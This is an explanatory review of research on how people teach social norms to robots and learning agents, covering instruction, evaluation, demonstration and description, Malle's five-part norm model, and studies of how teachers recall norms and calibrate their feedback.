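# How People Teach Norms to Learning Agents and Adjust Their Feedback

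## What it means to teach a norm to a learning agent

Norm teaching means getting a robot or software agent to follow the social and moral rules of the people around it. People teach agents much as they teach each other, by telling the learner what to do, judging what it did, demonstrating the behavior, or explaining the rule. The subject spans robotics, machine learning and social psychology. It concerns machines that enter places such as hospitals and schools, where people expect a great deal of one another, most of it unwritten.

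Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, sketch a case in which a supervising nurse tells a hospital robot to deliver Ms. Jones's medication to her room. Suppose the door is closed. The robot's quickest option is to open it and roll in, but the nurse would rather it didn't. She can instruct the robot by saying "knock and wait" before it moves. She can evaluate its behavior by letting it roll in and then saying "that was rude". She can demonstrate the norm by knocking, waiting for an answer and going in herself while the robot's camera is on her. Or she can describe the norm by saying "on this ward nobody enters a closed room unannounced". The description doesn't specify the robot's next move, but the robot can use it to work out what to do at this door and at others.

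Each of these four signals leaves something different unclear. "Knock and wait" specifies the action, but not whether it applies only to this door or to every door, or whether it applies at night. "That was rude" rules out what the robot just did, but doesn't identify the fault, which might have been the speed or the noise, or what would have been right. A demonstration gives one complete example of acceptable behavior, but includes accidental details. The description covers the most cases, but the robot has to work out what counts as announcing oneself.

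Researchers divide the field in several ways. Baraka, Idrees and colleagues, in *Human-Interactive Robot Learning* (2025), list demonstration, correction, evaluation and ranking, and treat natural language as a medium for more than one of them. A spoken correction is mostly an instruction given after a mistake, and a ranking is an evaluation of several attempts against each other. Baraka and colleagues note that evaluation is easy to give but often not specific enough to guide the learner, while demonstration requires a teacher who can perform the task.

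The choice between instructing and describing has a fairly crisp theory. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, assume a teacher who wants the learner to do well over H choices, of which only the present one is in view. The value of an utterance is then

U = (1/H) × U(now) + (1 − 1/H) × U(later)

where U(now) is how well the learner will do in the present situation after hearing it, and U(later) is how well it will do on average in situations the teacher can't foresee. With H = 1 only the present counts and an instruction is best. With H = 4 three quarters of the weight lies on unseen situations, where descriptions generalise better. In an online game 99 people advised tourists on picking mushrooms, and they mostly behaved this way: they favoured instructions for a tourist with one patch to visit and descriptions for tourists with more. Mushrooms are not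 norms, since a tourist who picks a bad one has let nobody down. But the reasoning seems to carry over. A nurse who walks beside the robot needs only "knock and wait"; one who will leave it alone on the night shift does better to state the rule.

Parents may also favor description over instruction. *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (2021), a paper on agents that set their own goals, notes that describing is a key part of how parents teach language to infants, and that parents rarely use the instruction-based approach that dominates research on language-guided agents.

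### The five parts of a norm

Malle and colleagues define a norm as a community's rule to do or not do something in a particular context, which enough members follow and demand of one another. They write it as N = ⟨S, C, A, D_f, P⟩. The figures in the last column below are invented for illustration.

| Part | What it fixes | At Ms. Jones's door |
|---|---|---|
| Community (S) | The people among whom the rule holds | Staff, patients and visitors on this ward |
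| Context (C) | The circumstances that bring the rule into play | Bringing medication to a patient's room, door closed, no emergency |
| Action (A) | What one does or refrains from doing | Knock and wait for an answer |
| Deontic force (D_f) | How strongly people demand it, from −1 (strongest prohibition) through 0 (permission) to +1 (strongest prescription) | A firm prescription, say +0.8 |
| Prevalence (P) | How far people in fact obey | Staff knock nine times in ten |

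A norm's force (how strongly people demand that others follow it) and its prevalence (how many people follow it) usually go together, but Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, argue for keeping them separate. People can still demand that others follow a declining norm after most have stopped following it, and many people may follow a weak norm because doing so benefits them. On a ward where hurried staff have stopped knocking, every patient may still expect them to knock, and a robot that copied the staff would learn to enter without knocking. Olson and Forbus (2022), in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, build this distinction between what is normal and what is normative into a system that learns norms from text.

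Copying has other limits too, which is a large part of why people need to teach norms. People who comply with a prohibition typically do nothing that an observer could record. Behaviour may also be common only because many people want to do it. Malle, Bello and Scheutz give the example of a beach where many people eat ice cream and many stand in line for it, but only standing in line follows a norm.

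The five parts also help to sort a learner's mistakes, and Malle and colleagues distinguish three kinds. The robot may misread the context, for instance by missing that a doctor is already in the room. It may lack a relevant norm, or it may have the right norms with the wrong force, so that it puts getting in quickly above announcing itself. Saying only "that was rude" would fit any of these mistakes, but each needs a different correction from the teacher: a label for the situation, an additional rule, or a remark that one thing matters more than another.

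### Preferences, goals and values

Malle and colleagues distinguish norms from preferences and goals by their deontic force, meaning that people demand norms of one another. In their example, many people put milk in their coffee, but nobody demands it of anyone else, so it is a widespread preference, whereas queuing for the coffee is a norm. When a robot brings Ms. Jones her medication, getting it to her bedside is the robot's goal, and liking her cup on the left of the tray is her preference. Her privacy is a value, an ideal that the staff can honour in many ways, such as knocking, calling through the door or coming back later. A norm requires one of these actions on one kind of occasion.

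These distinctions are easier to define than to apply in teaching, because the robot usually hears from one person at a time. When a nurse says "that was rude", she may be expressing the ward's rule or her own taste, and the words are the same either way. Malle and colleagues observe that an ordinary learning agent's reward function would not separate the two either. They propose drawing many teachers from the community where the robot will work, and letting the robot point out inconsistencies and ask about them. This helps, though they give no number for "enough members".

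### The learning loop

A state is the situation as the robot represents it, for example a corridor, a closed door and medication on board. An action is something the robot can do in that state, such as rolling in, knocking or turning back. The policy is its current rule for choosing actions, usually a probability for each action in each state. The reward function assigns numbers to states or actions, and the robot looks for the policy that collects the highest total over time. The states, actions, reward function and probabilities with which actions lead from one state to the next make up a Markov decision process, the standard model in the field.

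In each round of teaching, the robot acts on its policy, the teacher responds, and the robot updates the policy. Suppose that at a closed door the robot rolls in with probability 0.7, knocks with probability 0.2 and turns back with probability 0.1. If it rolls in and the teacher says "That was rude", the 0.7 falls, but the freed probability could as easily go to turning back as to knocking. If the teacher says "Knock and wait", the 0.2 rises directly. The agent in *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback* (Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) updates its policy indirectly. It keeps an estimate of the reward function, revises the estimate after each response so that the resulting policy fits the feedback better, and then acts on the new policy.

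Some algorithms treat praise as a reward, but praise gives the learner more immediate information about its actions. *Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions* (2019) explains that evaluative feedback informs the learner about every action it performs, whereas the effect of a reward function has to spread step by step through all the states and actions that lead up to the reward. A robot rewarded only at the bedside needs many deliveries to learn which turn in the corridor was good, but a nurse can tell it as soon as it makes the turn.

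### Why a norm is harder to teach than a task

Anyone can check whether a robot has put medication on a bedside table by looking at the table. That doesn't show whether the robot followed the norm of knocking first, because Ms. Jones has her medication either way. In *How Much Progress Did I Make*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2024) tested a teaching signal in which teachers reported what percentage of a task was complete. This worked well for tasks like adding toppings to ice cream, but teachers would rate the delivery to Ms. Jones as 100 percent complete whether or not the robot knocked.

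A standard decision process has the same problem, since it values an action by the state it produces. One reply is that Ms. Jones is happier after a polite delivery, so the end states do differ. Malle and colleagues answer that the robot would then have to represent her psychological state and tune its rewards to it, which is demanding, whereas a robot that follows the norm can knock without knowing what knocking achieves. Another reply is to include the robot's history in the state ("entered without knocking") and penalise it. This works for one norm, but with many norms the number of states explodes. *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback* still uses rewards, treating a whole set of context-specific norms as a reward function. This approach may leave the agent without an explicit rule. Malle, Bello and Scheutz object that an agent that has learned only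 how to behave can't say which norm it followed or recognise that two norms conflict.

Norms also conflict with efficiency. Knocking takes time, which is easier to measure than the value of having knocked. Malle and colleagues propose to put both on the scale of deontic force by making "be efficient" a norm of its own, with a mild force of perhaps 0.3, and to have the robot plan to keep its total penalty for violations low. The robot would get no reward for complying, because it could otherwise accumulate endless reward for all the prohibitions it isn't breaking at any given moment.

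The severity of the conflict depends partly on the teaching. Hsiung and colleagues used simulated teachers to guide an agent across a small grid to a goal, with forbidden cells representing prohibited rooms. When the teacher judged the long-run prospects of the agent's current policy, far-sighted agents reached the goal but broke many rules, while short-sighted agents broke few rules but rarely reached the goal. When the teacher judged only the latest action and assumed exemplary behaviour afterwards, far-sighted agents reached the goal with few violations.

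A robot must also learn the context in which each norm applies. "Be quiet in a patient's room" and "announce yourself when you bring medication to a patient's room" seem contradictory until the robot learns that they apply to different situations. The relevant context includes the place, the time, the people present, their roles and the robot's own role. A robot that watched a classroom without understanding roles would conclude that the teacher keeps breaking the rules for pupils. Norms also transfer poorly between places. When Malle and colleagues asked people what one is supposed to do in eight everyday places, most of the prescriptions came up for only one place, so a robot taught how to behave in a patient's room has learned little about how to behave in the break room.

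### Calibration

A nurse calibrates when she adjusts the kind, amount or strictness of her teaching to the difficulty of the task and to how the robot is doing. For example, she might say "knock and wait" on the first morning, and by the end of the week speak up only when something goes wrong. The word "calibrate" is used both for the claim that teachers respond to the learner and for the claim that their response helps it learn, and the two are easy to confuse.

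There is direct evidence that people adjust their teaching when the subject is norms. *Calibrated Human-Robot Teaching* (2023) reports that people teaching a simulated robot how to behave in a healthcare setting mostly used both instruction and evaluation, and shifted between them depending on the difficulty of the task, the robot's latest action and its performance so far. Chi and Malle (2023), in *When People Teach a Robot, They Systematically Choose Their Strategies*, report that growing trust also influences how people teach.

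Adjusting feedback in response to a robot does not necessarily help it learn. A nurse who loses patience after the third mistake and switches from instructing to scolding has responded to the robot but stopped telling it what to do. Cakmak and Thomaz (2010) compared everyday teachers of a robot with a theoretically optimal one, in a task unrelated to norms. Without guidance, people fell short in several respects. They could teach much faster with the optimal strategy, though parts of it did not come naturally. What people do spontaneously is therefore poor evidence of what works. *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration* (2019) notes that designers may simply assume a teacher will read the robot correctly and adjust, and that few researchers had examined how novices do so from one step to the next.

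*Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (2019) separated the two claims in its hypotheses for a study in which 87 people taught an on-screen agent to sort clutter into bins. It predicted first that teachers who could see the agent's best guess would adapt their strategy, and second that this adaptation would improve the agent's learning. Testing the second prediction requires an agent that actually learns, because if the experimenter scripts the agent's improvement in advance, the teacher's choices can't affect the outcome.

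### Where the evidence comes from

Simulated robots are cheap, and every participant can face the same sequence of mistakes. Online games like the mushroom one share this advantage and can isolate a single decision, but participants choose from fixed menus instead of speaking freely. With physical robots, Yu and colleagues collected demonstrations from 40 non-experts in a public space. These included exploratory moves, abandoned attempts and slips at the controls, so a demonstration does not always show what the teacher wants, as some algorithms assume it does. Kassem, Gietl and colleagues (2025), in *RoboTeach*, studied how a student robot's initial skill and learning rate affect the people who demonstrate object placement to it. Tarakli (2026) took robots into primary schools, where pupils taught them by evaluative feedback, but the results concern how engaged the children were and how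 much they retained.

Most expectations about how people will treat a robot come from research on human pupils. Baraka and colleagues report that people teaching robots tend to use the same strategies they use with children, such as monitoring the learner's understanding and adjusting their help to it. This makes the comparison useful, but a child already knows a good deal about closed doors and privacy that the robot doesn't.

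In research on teaching norms, the studies with human teachers used a simulated robot, while the study that measured whether an agent learned to respect norm-like limits used simulated teachers. Hsiung and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated teachers mixed instruction and evaluation at random, whereas people probably choose between them in some systematic way.

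## Which norms people call to mind and what they leave unsaid

A nurse can only teach the robot the norms that occur to her while she is teaching, and many won't, because she has followed most of the ward's norms for so long. Malle and colleagues ran two experiments on which norms come to mind when people look at pictures of everyday places. In one, participants listed a place's norms from memory, and in the other they only had to recognise them. Neither experiment involved teaching a robot, so the results show which norms a teacher could recall or recognise, and only indirectly which ones she would mention.

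### Listing norms from memory

For the listing experiment, Malle and colleagues recruited 80 people online. Each person saw pictures of four of eight places (a library, a beach, a cave, a boardroom, a restaurant, a public bathroom, a jogging path and a vegetable harvest). They had up to 60 seconds per picture to type whatever came to mind, with some listing what one is "supposed to do here" and others what one is "not allowed to do here".

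People named between 3.7 and 7.4 norms per place on average, and about 1.5 fewer when asked about prohibitions. They also agreed less about prohibitions. On average, 77 percent of people wrote down a place's most common prescription, but agreement fell quickly, to about a fifth or less by the tenth norm on the list. Prescriptions were also much more specific to one place. Of the 80 most common prescriptions (ten per place), 70 came up for only one place, compared with 37 of the 80 most common prohibitions. This makes some sense, since a rule against littering applies almost anywhere, while people are expected to check out books only at a library.

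Malle, Austerweil and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations*, report the listing experiment again, with an extra group who listed what one is allowed to do. The places and several of the figures are the same, so the data appear to be largely the same and shouldn't count as a second confirmation. But they also ran a new version with 120 people per type of norm and 30 seconds per place, and prohibitions were again fewer, less agreed on and less specific. This time they asked what is "forbidden", which addresses the worry that people are just slow to process "not allowed". They also asked some people what they would *want* to do in each place. The answers overlapped with the prescriptions but were clearly distinguishable from them, so people asked for norms are not just listing their own wishes.

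### Recognising norms

In the recognition experiment, 100 people saw four places, each with 14 actions, and pressed a key to say whether each action was prescribed there (or, for other participants, prohibited). Seven of the actions came from the lists for that place and seven from the lists for other places. People accepted the place's own prescriptions 92 or 93 percent of the time, depending on the wording, and those from other places about half the time. They hardly distinguished between the place's own prohibitions and those from other places, accepting both 70 to 82 percent of the time. They also recognised a place's own prescriptions in 1.1 to 1.2 seconds, but did not recognise its prohibitions as quickly.

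Malle, Austerweil and colleagues recruited 360 people for a larger version with all eight places:

| Type of norm | "Yes" to the place's own norms | "Yes" to norms from other places | Time to say "yes" to own norms | Time to say "yes" to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 95% | 51% | 1,087 ms | 1,330 ms |
| Permissions | 98% | 65% | 1,095 ms | 1,318 ms |
| Prohibitions | 83% | 68% | 1,522 ms | 1,374 ms |

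Their explanation is that seeing a place brings its prescriptions to mind at once, whereas a prohibition comes to mind only when somebody considers the action it rules out. It would be wasteful for people to think of everything they mustn't do at a beach each time they saw one. Rules are needed only against things people might consider doing there, which is why some beaches need a rule against nudity but none needs one against murder. The opposite result would not have been surprising, since bad things often weigh more heavily in people's minds than good ones, which suggests that prohibitions should come to mind first.

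Prohibitions may simply be more general than prescriptions, in which case people who accept an imported one are often right. Malle, Austerweil and colleagues respond to this objection with a signal-detection analysis, which measures how well people tell a place's own norms from imported ones, separately from their general readiness to say yes. The score was 0.50 for prohibitions and 1.44 for prescriptions. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because the analysis counts a "yes" to an imported prohibition as a mistake even if the prohibition does hold in that place. But generality can't easily explain why people were also slower and less sure about a place's own prohibitions.

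The choice of places may matter more. The 2021 paper acknowledges that people might think of more prohibitions in dangerous settings and agree on them more. A hospital ward, with its drugs and infections, could well be such a setting.

People evidently know many more norms than they volunteer. When they had to list prescriptions and permissions, agreement on even the top five ranged from 30 to 75 percent, but they accepted 95 percent of a place's prescriptions when they only had to recognise them. This gap between listing and recognising is probably the most useful result for teaching.

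### Do teachers leave out prohibitions?

Malle and colleagues infer from these results that people will teach a robot prescriptions more readily than prohibitions. That would be unfortunate, because a robot can't easily learn prohibitions by watching people obey them. Malle, Bello and Scheutz point out that people also rarely state norms aloud, and that hardly anyone gets praise for not cheating on a test. This leaves disapproval after a violation, which means someone must break a norm before the robot can learn it. Such disapproval is also rarest in communities that keep their norms well, where one would most want to train a robot.

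The inference is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it directly. In a direct test, people would teach a robot freely and researchers would count the prescriptions and prohibitions. *Calibrated Human-Robot Teaching* comes close, since its participants taught norms to a simulated healthcare robot, but they chose between instructing and evaluating. That is a different distinction, because an instruction can state a prohibition ("Don't go in yet") and an evaluation can support a prescription ("good, you knocked").

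The shortfall may also shrink once teaching is under way. If people recall a prohibition when they consider the prohibited action, then seeing the robot about to roll through Ms. Jones's closed door should remind the nurse of the rule. There is stronger reason to expect a shortfall when the nurse briefs the robot in advance.

### The starting norm base and the norm-learning game

Malle and colleagues propose a remedy that draws on more than the teacher's memory. The designers first decide which community the robot will serve and in what role. They then collect norms with the two kinds of experiment described above, and add what they find in training materials, hospital manuals and interviews. The result is a *starting norm base*, which can be pictured as a cube whose dimensions are contexts, actions and degrees of deontic force. A slice of the cube holds the norms for one context and leaves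 out the many actions that don't matter there. For a nursing robot, the designers would begin with a dozen or so broad contexts, such as the break room, the hallway and the patient's room.

The robot then plays a *norm-learning game* with people from the community. The teacher describes the situation (for example, the robot is at the front desk) and gives the robot a task, such as taking Ms. Jones her medication. The robot proposes a plan, the teacher corrects it, and the robot updates its norm base. In the first, text-only version, the robot has a short list of possible actions and the teacher chooses from a few types of correction. Later versions would use virtual reality and freer language, and a physical robot would enter the ward only after doing well in these.

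Because the actions in the game aren't real, the robot can propose a forbidden one and the teacher can object before anyone is harmed. The teacher also only has to recognise what is wrong with a plan, which the experiments suggest people do much better than listing rules from scratch.

In the game, the teacher can correct each of the three mistakes described earlier. If the robot has the wrong context, she relabels it ("No, we aren't in the patient room") and may point out features that identify the right one. If a norm is missing, she adds it, for example that the robot must ask for the chief physician's permission when it picks up pain medication. If the deontic force is wrong, she says which action matters more, and the robot keeps both actions in its norm set and adjusts their force. Malle and colleagues note that "matters more" often means "do this first", so the robot must represent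 the order of actions as well as their importance.

The teacher still has to work out which correction to make, and a new rule won't help if the robot has misidentified its location as the hallway.

The 2020 paper proposes the game but does not test it. The closest thing to a test of the learning side is *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback*, which reports faster learning in a grid world when teachers could say which rooms were acceptable instead of how to move through each one.

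### Words for how strongly a norm holds

A teacher who wants to correct deontic force will mostly do it with words, so it matters whether people agree on how strong the words are. Malle, in *Graded Representations of Norm Strength* (2020), tested this in four studies with English terms. In the last one, 201 recruits imagined that someone was teaching them the norms of a community they had just joined. If that person calls an action "expected", or "barred", how strongly does the community want it, or want to deter it? They answered on a scale from 1 ("a little bit") to 11 ("extremely"), and Malle kept the terms that people separated most cleanly:

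| Prescription | Mean rating | Prohibition | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| required | 10.30 | forbidden | 10.58 |
| expected | 8.87 | barred | 9.47 |
| called for | 7.31 | unacceptable | 7.31 |
| encouraged | 6.31 | objectionable | 5.89 |
| suggested | 5.36 | frowned upon | 4.25 |

Terms that appeared in both of the first two studies fell in almost the same order whether people ranked them or rated them (a correlation of 0.98). Individual raters agreed more with the group as a whole than with one another, so a robot should rely more on how the ward's staff as a group use "unacceptable" than on how one nurse uses it.

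Turning these ratings straight into values of deontic force would be rash, because Malle leaves open whether the steps between the words are equal and whether "unacceptable" means the same for a rude entrance as for serious harm. A robot can reasonably conclude that a forbidden action is worse than an objectionable one, but it can't work out from the ratings how many objectionable actions would be as bad as one forbidden action.

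### Steps that teachers skip

People also leave things out within a single rule. *Issues in Human/Robot Task Structuring and Teaching* (Saunders, Otero and Nehaniv, 2007) describes two small studies at the University of Hertfordshire, neither about norms. In one, four people trained a miniature robot to keep its gripper arm raised and to lower it only when a light shone on it. The teachers used a computer interface to move the robot through the right actions, and the robot stored each action with the situation in which it occurred. Later, the robot would find the stored situation most like its current one and repeat the action.

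All four teachers taught the robot to lower its raised arm when the light came on and to raise its lowered arm when the light went off. None of them taught it to keep the arm down while the light was on, or up while the light was off. When they tested it, the robot lowered its arm when the light came on, immediately raised it again, and repeated this for as long as the light stayed on. This surprised all the teachers. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the teachers assumed an unspoken "and keep it there", which another person would have understood.

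The teachers skipped cases where the right thing to do is nothing. Four people and one toy task are not much evidence, but the omission is familiar, and many norms include such cases. For example, "knock and wait" includes standing still until Ms. Jones answers, and a nurse who demonstrates it may not think of standing still as something to teach.

In the other study, people showed a robot how to lay a table in an ordinary flat. The experimenters had asked them to show each object, then where it goes, and to point. The paper describes four of the twelve participants, chosen to illustrate the range of styles. One was careful and said things like "Put the knife on the right hand side of the plate on the table". Another said only that the plate goes "in the middle". A third said "The glass on the right hand side" but not what it was to the right of. The fourth began with "Put the plate here"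 and after that mostly just named the objects. The robot had no learning system, and a hidden operator made it say "I understand" and "OK" throughout. The teachers therefore had little reason to say more, and they might have taught better if the robot had looked puzzled.

Saunders and colleagues suggest that a robot could look for gaps in what it has learned, as a compiler flags an "if" without a matching "else", and report them to the teacher. They also suggest fitting the lesson to the way people think about the task, for instance by letting them show all the objects first and then all the positions. They wonder how much people will tolerate being asked for more detail about something they consider simple.

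The robots of 2007 could use only what people had taught them. A robot that runs on a language model starts with a fair knowledge of norms about things like closed doors and table settings, so it can fill many of these gaps itself. It can't do this for rules peculiar to one community. *NormGym* (2026) therefore tests agents on 50 arbitrary norms, which they have to learn from how others behave and react. On a ward, the omissions that cause problems may be the local habits that no outsider could guess, and longtime staff may be the least likely to notice that these need explaining.

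### When teachers disagree

If nurses teach the robot different things about the same door, the simplest response is to average their values. Suppose five nurses give knocking a force of +0.9 and five give it −0.3 because it wakes the patients. The average is +0.3, a mild prescription that none of the ten believes in. Malle and colleagues would allow the robot to store a range instead of a single value, which records the doubt. But a wide range doesn't show whether the teachers disagree or are unsure.

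Some apparent disagreement about norms is only a difference in preference. *InterSocialBench* (2026) used a Chinese questionnaire to ask people what a companion robot should do. In one scenario, the robot's battery is low and it has a mobility task in about 25 minutes. Of 17 respondents, 14 marked docking as appropriate and two as inappropriate. Twelve marked quiet companionship as appropriate, but only one preferred it. A robot that asked only for preferences might have concluded that keeping someone company was inappropriate.

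People can also differ in how they apply a rule that sounds uncontroversial. *Where Norms and References Collide* (2026) covers household norms such as serving with clean kitchen items. For that norm, 58.6 percent of 145 answers were full matches and another third were partial matches. Agreement between people was low, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.215, where 0 means chance and 1 means complete agreement. This score may overstate the disagreement because it is based on the exact object each person named, so two people who chose different clean spoons could count as disagreeing.

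Another option is to model each person separately. Ozbey, Doğan and colleagues (2026), in *StARS*, borrow a method from the systems that recommend films. In its basic form, the predicted appropriateness of action a in scene i for person u is

score = (p_u ⊙ q_i) · r_a + b_u + b_i + b

where p_u, q_i and r_a are lists of numbers that the system learns for the person, the scene and the action, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The term b_u captures whether the person is generally strict or lenient, b_i does the same for the scene, and b is an overall baseline. The full version adds features of the scene, such as its layout. One of the two datasets has 444 people with about 21 judgements each, so the system has to fill in most of a person's opinions from those of people who judge similarly. Ozbey and colleagues report that this consistently improved agreement with the individual raters.

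That is useful for a robot serving drinks to one person at home, but it is incomplete as an account of norms. A norm is what a community demands of its members, and a robot that adapts to each person's standard has no way to choose among them when Ms. Jones, her visitor and the nurse are all in the room. *LEMUR* (2026) has the same limitation. It learns a separate reward model for each of two simulated teachers, but the agent still has to decide which teacher to follow. On one simulated running task, it achieved over 90 percent of the return of an agent trained on the true rewards, even when the teachers' priorities were almost opposite.

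Leaving that choice to the learner is also risky. *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning* (2025) reports that learning agents overwhelmingly preferred conservative teachers who gave low but consistent rewards over teachers who gave much higher ones. Such caution may be welcome on a ward, but a teacher can give consistent feedback and still be wrong about what the community expects.

The robot should probably check the context first, since a day nurse and a night nurse may both be right about knocking. It can then ask whether each is stating a rule or a preference, and keep their answers separate instead of averaging them. If a real conflict remains, the robot should put it to the people concerned. *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark for household robots, sets a similar standard for conflicting interests. If one person has asked for the only pair of scissors and another picks them up, the robot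 has to name the person affected and propose a compromise, an order of turns or a refusal. It fails if it simply acts. This standard reflects the designers' view of good behaviour, and it doesn't show that people teach better when a robot raises their disagreements.

Asking everyone also assumes that the teachers mean well. Malle, Bello and Scheutz mention Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to post abuse. They expect the community to make up for its bad teachers, as it does when children have bad teachers. This seems more likely on a hospital ward, where the staff know one another, than on the open internet.

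## How people choose between instructing and evaluating

A nurse who knows what the robot should do at Ms. Jones's door still has to decide how to teach it. She can instruct it to knock before it does anything else, or she can wait to hear what it intends to do and evaluate that. Vivienne Chi and Bertram Malle of Brown University have studied how people make this choice when teaching norms. Because hardly anyone else seems to have studied this, it helps to compare their results with what people do when they teach other things.

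### Chi and Malle's experiments

In each round of the experiment in *Calibrated Human-Robot Teaching*, the simulated healthcare robot faced a situation, and the participant chose either to instruct it or to evaluate an action it proposed. Most systems that learn from people accept only one teaching method, so they can't show how a teacher would divide her effort between two.

Of the participants, 89.5 percent used both instruction and evaluation. This is good evidence that an interface with only one method would be too narrow for most teachers, but weak evidence that they had reasons for switching. If a session had ten rounds, someone who flipped a coin in each round would use both methods with a probability of 1 − 2 × 0.5¹⁰, or 99.8 percent. The other 10.5 percent of participants probably had a firm preference, because people choosing at random would almost never stick to one method unless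 the sessions were very short.

The evidence for calibration is that people's choices between instructing and evaluating varied with the difficulty of the task, the robot's latest action and its progress so far. Chi and Malle's summary of their results doesn't give the direction or size of these effects, and each could plausibly be in either direction.

The difficulty of a situation can lead people either to instruct or to evaluate. If a situation is hard, the robot will probably get it wrong, which is a reason to instruct, but some hard situations are also hard to put into words. A nurse may see at once that the robot is standing too close to a grieving family but be unable to tell it where to stand, so she can only evaluate. The robot's latest action can also lead to either choice. After a mistake, one teacher will say what the robot should have done, while another will tell it that it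 was wrong. A robot with a good record doesn't need instructions for what it already knows, but its teacher may also decide that it is ready for instruction in finer points.

The same group has described its findings in slightly different terms elsewhere. According to *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback*, people choose based on the robot's perceived expertise and learning progress, and a conference poster by Chi and Malle adds people's emerging trust in the robot. Brown University lists a five-page paper by the pair, *Instruct or Evaluate* (2022), on how people choose to teach norms to social robots. All this work comes from one laboratory and apparently one kind of task, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation. The phrase "perceived expertise" is still useful, because teachers can respond only to what they believe the robot knows. If a robot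 guesses right by luck a few times, its teacher may stop instructing it too soon.

### Why a teacher might instruct first

One reason to expect people to instruct early and evaluate later is that evaluation takes fewer judgements once the robot usually guesses right. Suppose the robot has four possible actions at a door and only one is appropriate. The nurse can identify it with a single instruction. If the nurse only evaluates, a robot that guesses blindly and never repeats a rejected action needs an average of 2.25 judgements to learn which action is right. It either guesses right within three tries or rules out three actions and knows the fourth must be right. If the robot already has a 90 percent chance of proposing the right action first, the average falls to about 1.2. At that point the robot learns almost as quickly from evaluation as from instruction, and saying "good" is less work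 for the nurse than spelling out the action.

Evaluating early also has an advantage, because if the nurse instructs the robot before it has proposed anything, she doesn't find out what it would have done. A teacher who wants to know what the robot has already learned might therefore let it make a few proposals first, and give instructions only where it goes wrong.

### An invented session

In the invented session below, a teacher instructs the robot when she expects it to fail and evaluates it when she expects it to succeed. Other patterns would also fit Chi and Malle's findings.

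| Round | Situation | Good proposals before the round | What the teacher does | Her reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Closed door | None yet | Instructs: "Knock and wait" | She doesn't know what the robot knows |
| 2 | Another closed door | None yet | Evaluates: it proposes to knock, and she says "good" | She wants to see whether the instruction carried over |
| 3 | Visitors standing in the corridor | 1 of 1 | Evaluates: it proposes to push between them, and she says "that's rude" | Its last proposal was right |
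| 4 | Visitors in the corridor again | 1 of 2 | Instructs: "Say excuse me, then wait" | It has just failed, and it has little record to set against that |
| 5–8 | More doors and corridors | 1 of 2 at the start | Evaluates: "good", four times | It keeps getting them right |
| 9 | A patient is crying when the robot brings lunch | 5 of 6 | Instructs: "Leave the tray and call me" | The situation is new and delicate |
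| 10 | Closed door | 5 of 6 | Evaluates: it proposes to roll in, and she says "no" | The situation is easy and its record is good |
| 11 | Closed door | 5 of 7 | Evaluates: it proposes to knock, and she says "good" | One slip doesn't outweigh its record |

Rounds 4 and 11 both come straight after a mistake. The teacher instructs in round 4 but evaluates in round 11, because by then she has accumulated evidence of how the robot performs. In round 9 she goes back to instructing, even though the robot has been doing well, because the situation is hard.

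In rounds 5 to 8, by contrast, the tasks are easy, the latest proposal was usually right and the record is improving. An observer couldn't tell which of these the teacher was responding to. The same is true for most of a lesson with a steadily improving learner, so researchers who want to separate the three influences need rounds like 4, 9 and 11. A scripted robot helps because the experimenter can make it fail at an easy door after a run of successes.

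The script also limits the experiment, because Chi and Malle's robot improved on a schedule that the teaching couldn't change. A real learner might learn more from instructions than from evaluations, and its teacher could notice this and adjust. With a scripted robot, participants might credit whichever method they happened to be using when the robot began to improve. The experiment can therefore measure how people respond to success and failure, but not whether they would find the method that works best for a particular robot.

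The menu also limited participants to two options, so anyone who wanted to explain the reason for a rule, or to demonstrate it, had to instruct or evaluate instead. Hsiung and colleagues built a learner for the same two methods, so the resulting robot may well be able to use only these. Studies with open responses could test whether people would keep to them if they had more freedom.

### Teaching by chat message

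Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, let people teach a partner in whatever words they liked. This experiment was separate from the mushroom game, which Sumers also led, and did not involve norms. In each of 104 pairs, one person, the learner, steered an on-screen robot around a field of coloured shapes and had eight seconds to collect some. The shapes were worth between −10 and 10 points, but only the other person, the teacher, could see their values. After each attempt, the teacher could send chat messages with no time limit before the pair moved on to the next of ten levels. The size of both players' bonus depended on the learner's score.

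People responded to most attempts (63 percent) with some evaluation, such as "Keep it up excellent", and to 34 percent with descriptions, such as "I think Yellow is bad". Only 6 percent received what Sumers and colleagues call imperative feedback, an instruction given after the attempt that names the action the learner should have taken ("Top left would have been better"). These figures are approximate because the classifier that sorted the messages made some errors.

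Sumers and colleagues suggest that people rarely gave instructions because describing the valuable shapes was easier than spelling out the best route. The layout also changed at every level, so advice to go to the top left was out of date as soon as the learner heard it, while yellow stayed bad for the whole game. On a ward, an instruction can stay useful for longer because the robot will return to the same rooms. "Knock and wait" will still be right at Ms. Jones's door tomorrow.

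The low share of instructions may therefore be peculiar to the game. The share of descriptions is a bigger problem for the two-option menu, because a third of the attempts drew messages that were neither instructions nor evaluations. If Chi and Malle's participants wanted to tell the robot that patients need privacy, they had to express this as an instruction for one door or an evaluation of one proposal, so some of what the experiment counts as instructing could be an attempt to describe.

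The chat game does show the direction of the effect of progress. Teachers mostly described at first and evaluated more as the learners' scores rose. When the learners did badly on the sixth level, the teachers went back to describing. If they had only been tired of typing long messages, they would have had no reason to start again. But all the pairs played levels with the same distribution of rewards, so the sixth may just have been hard, and the teachers could have been reacting to the difficulty of the level, to the poor score, or to both.

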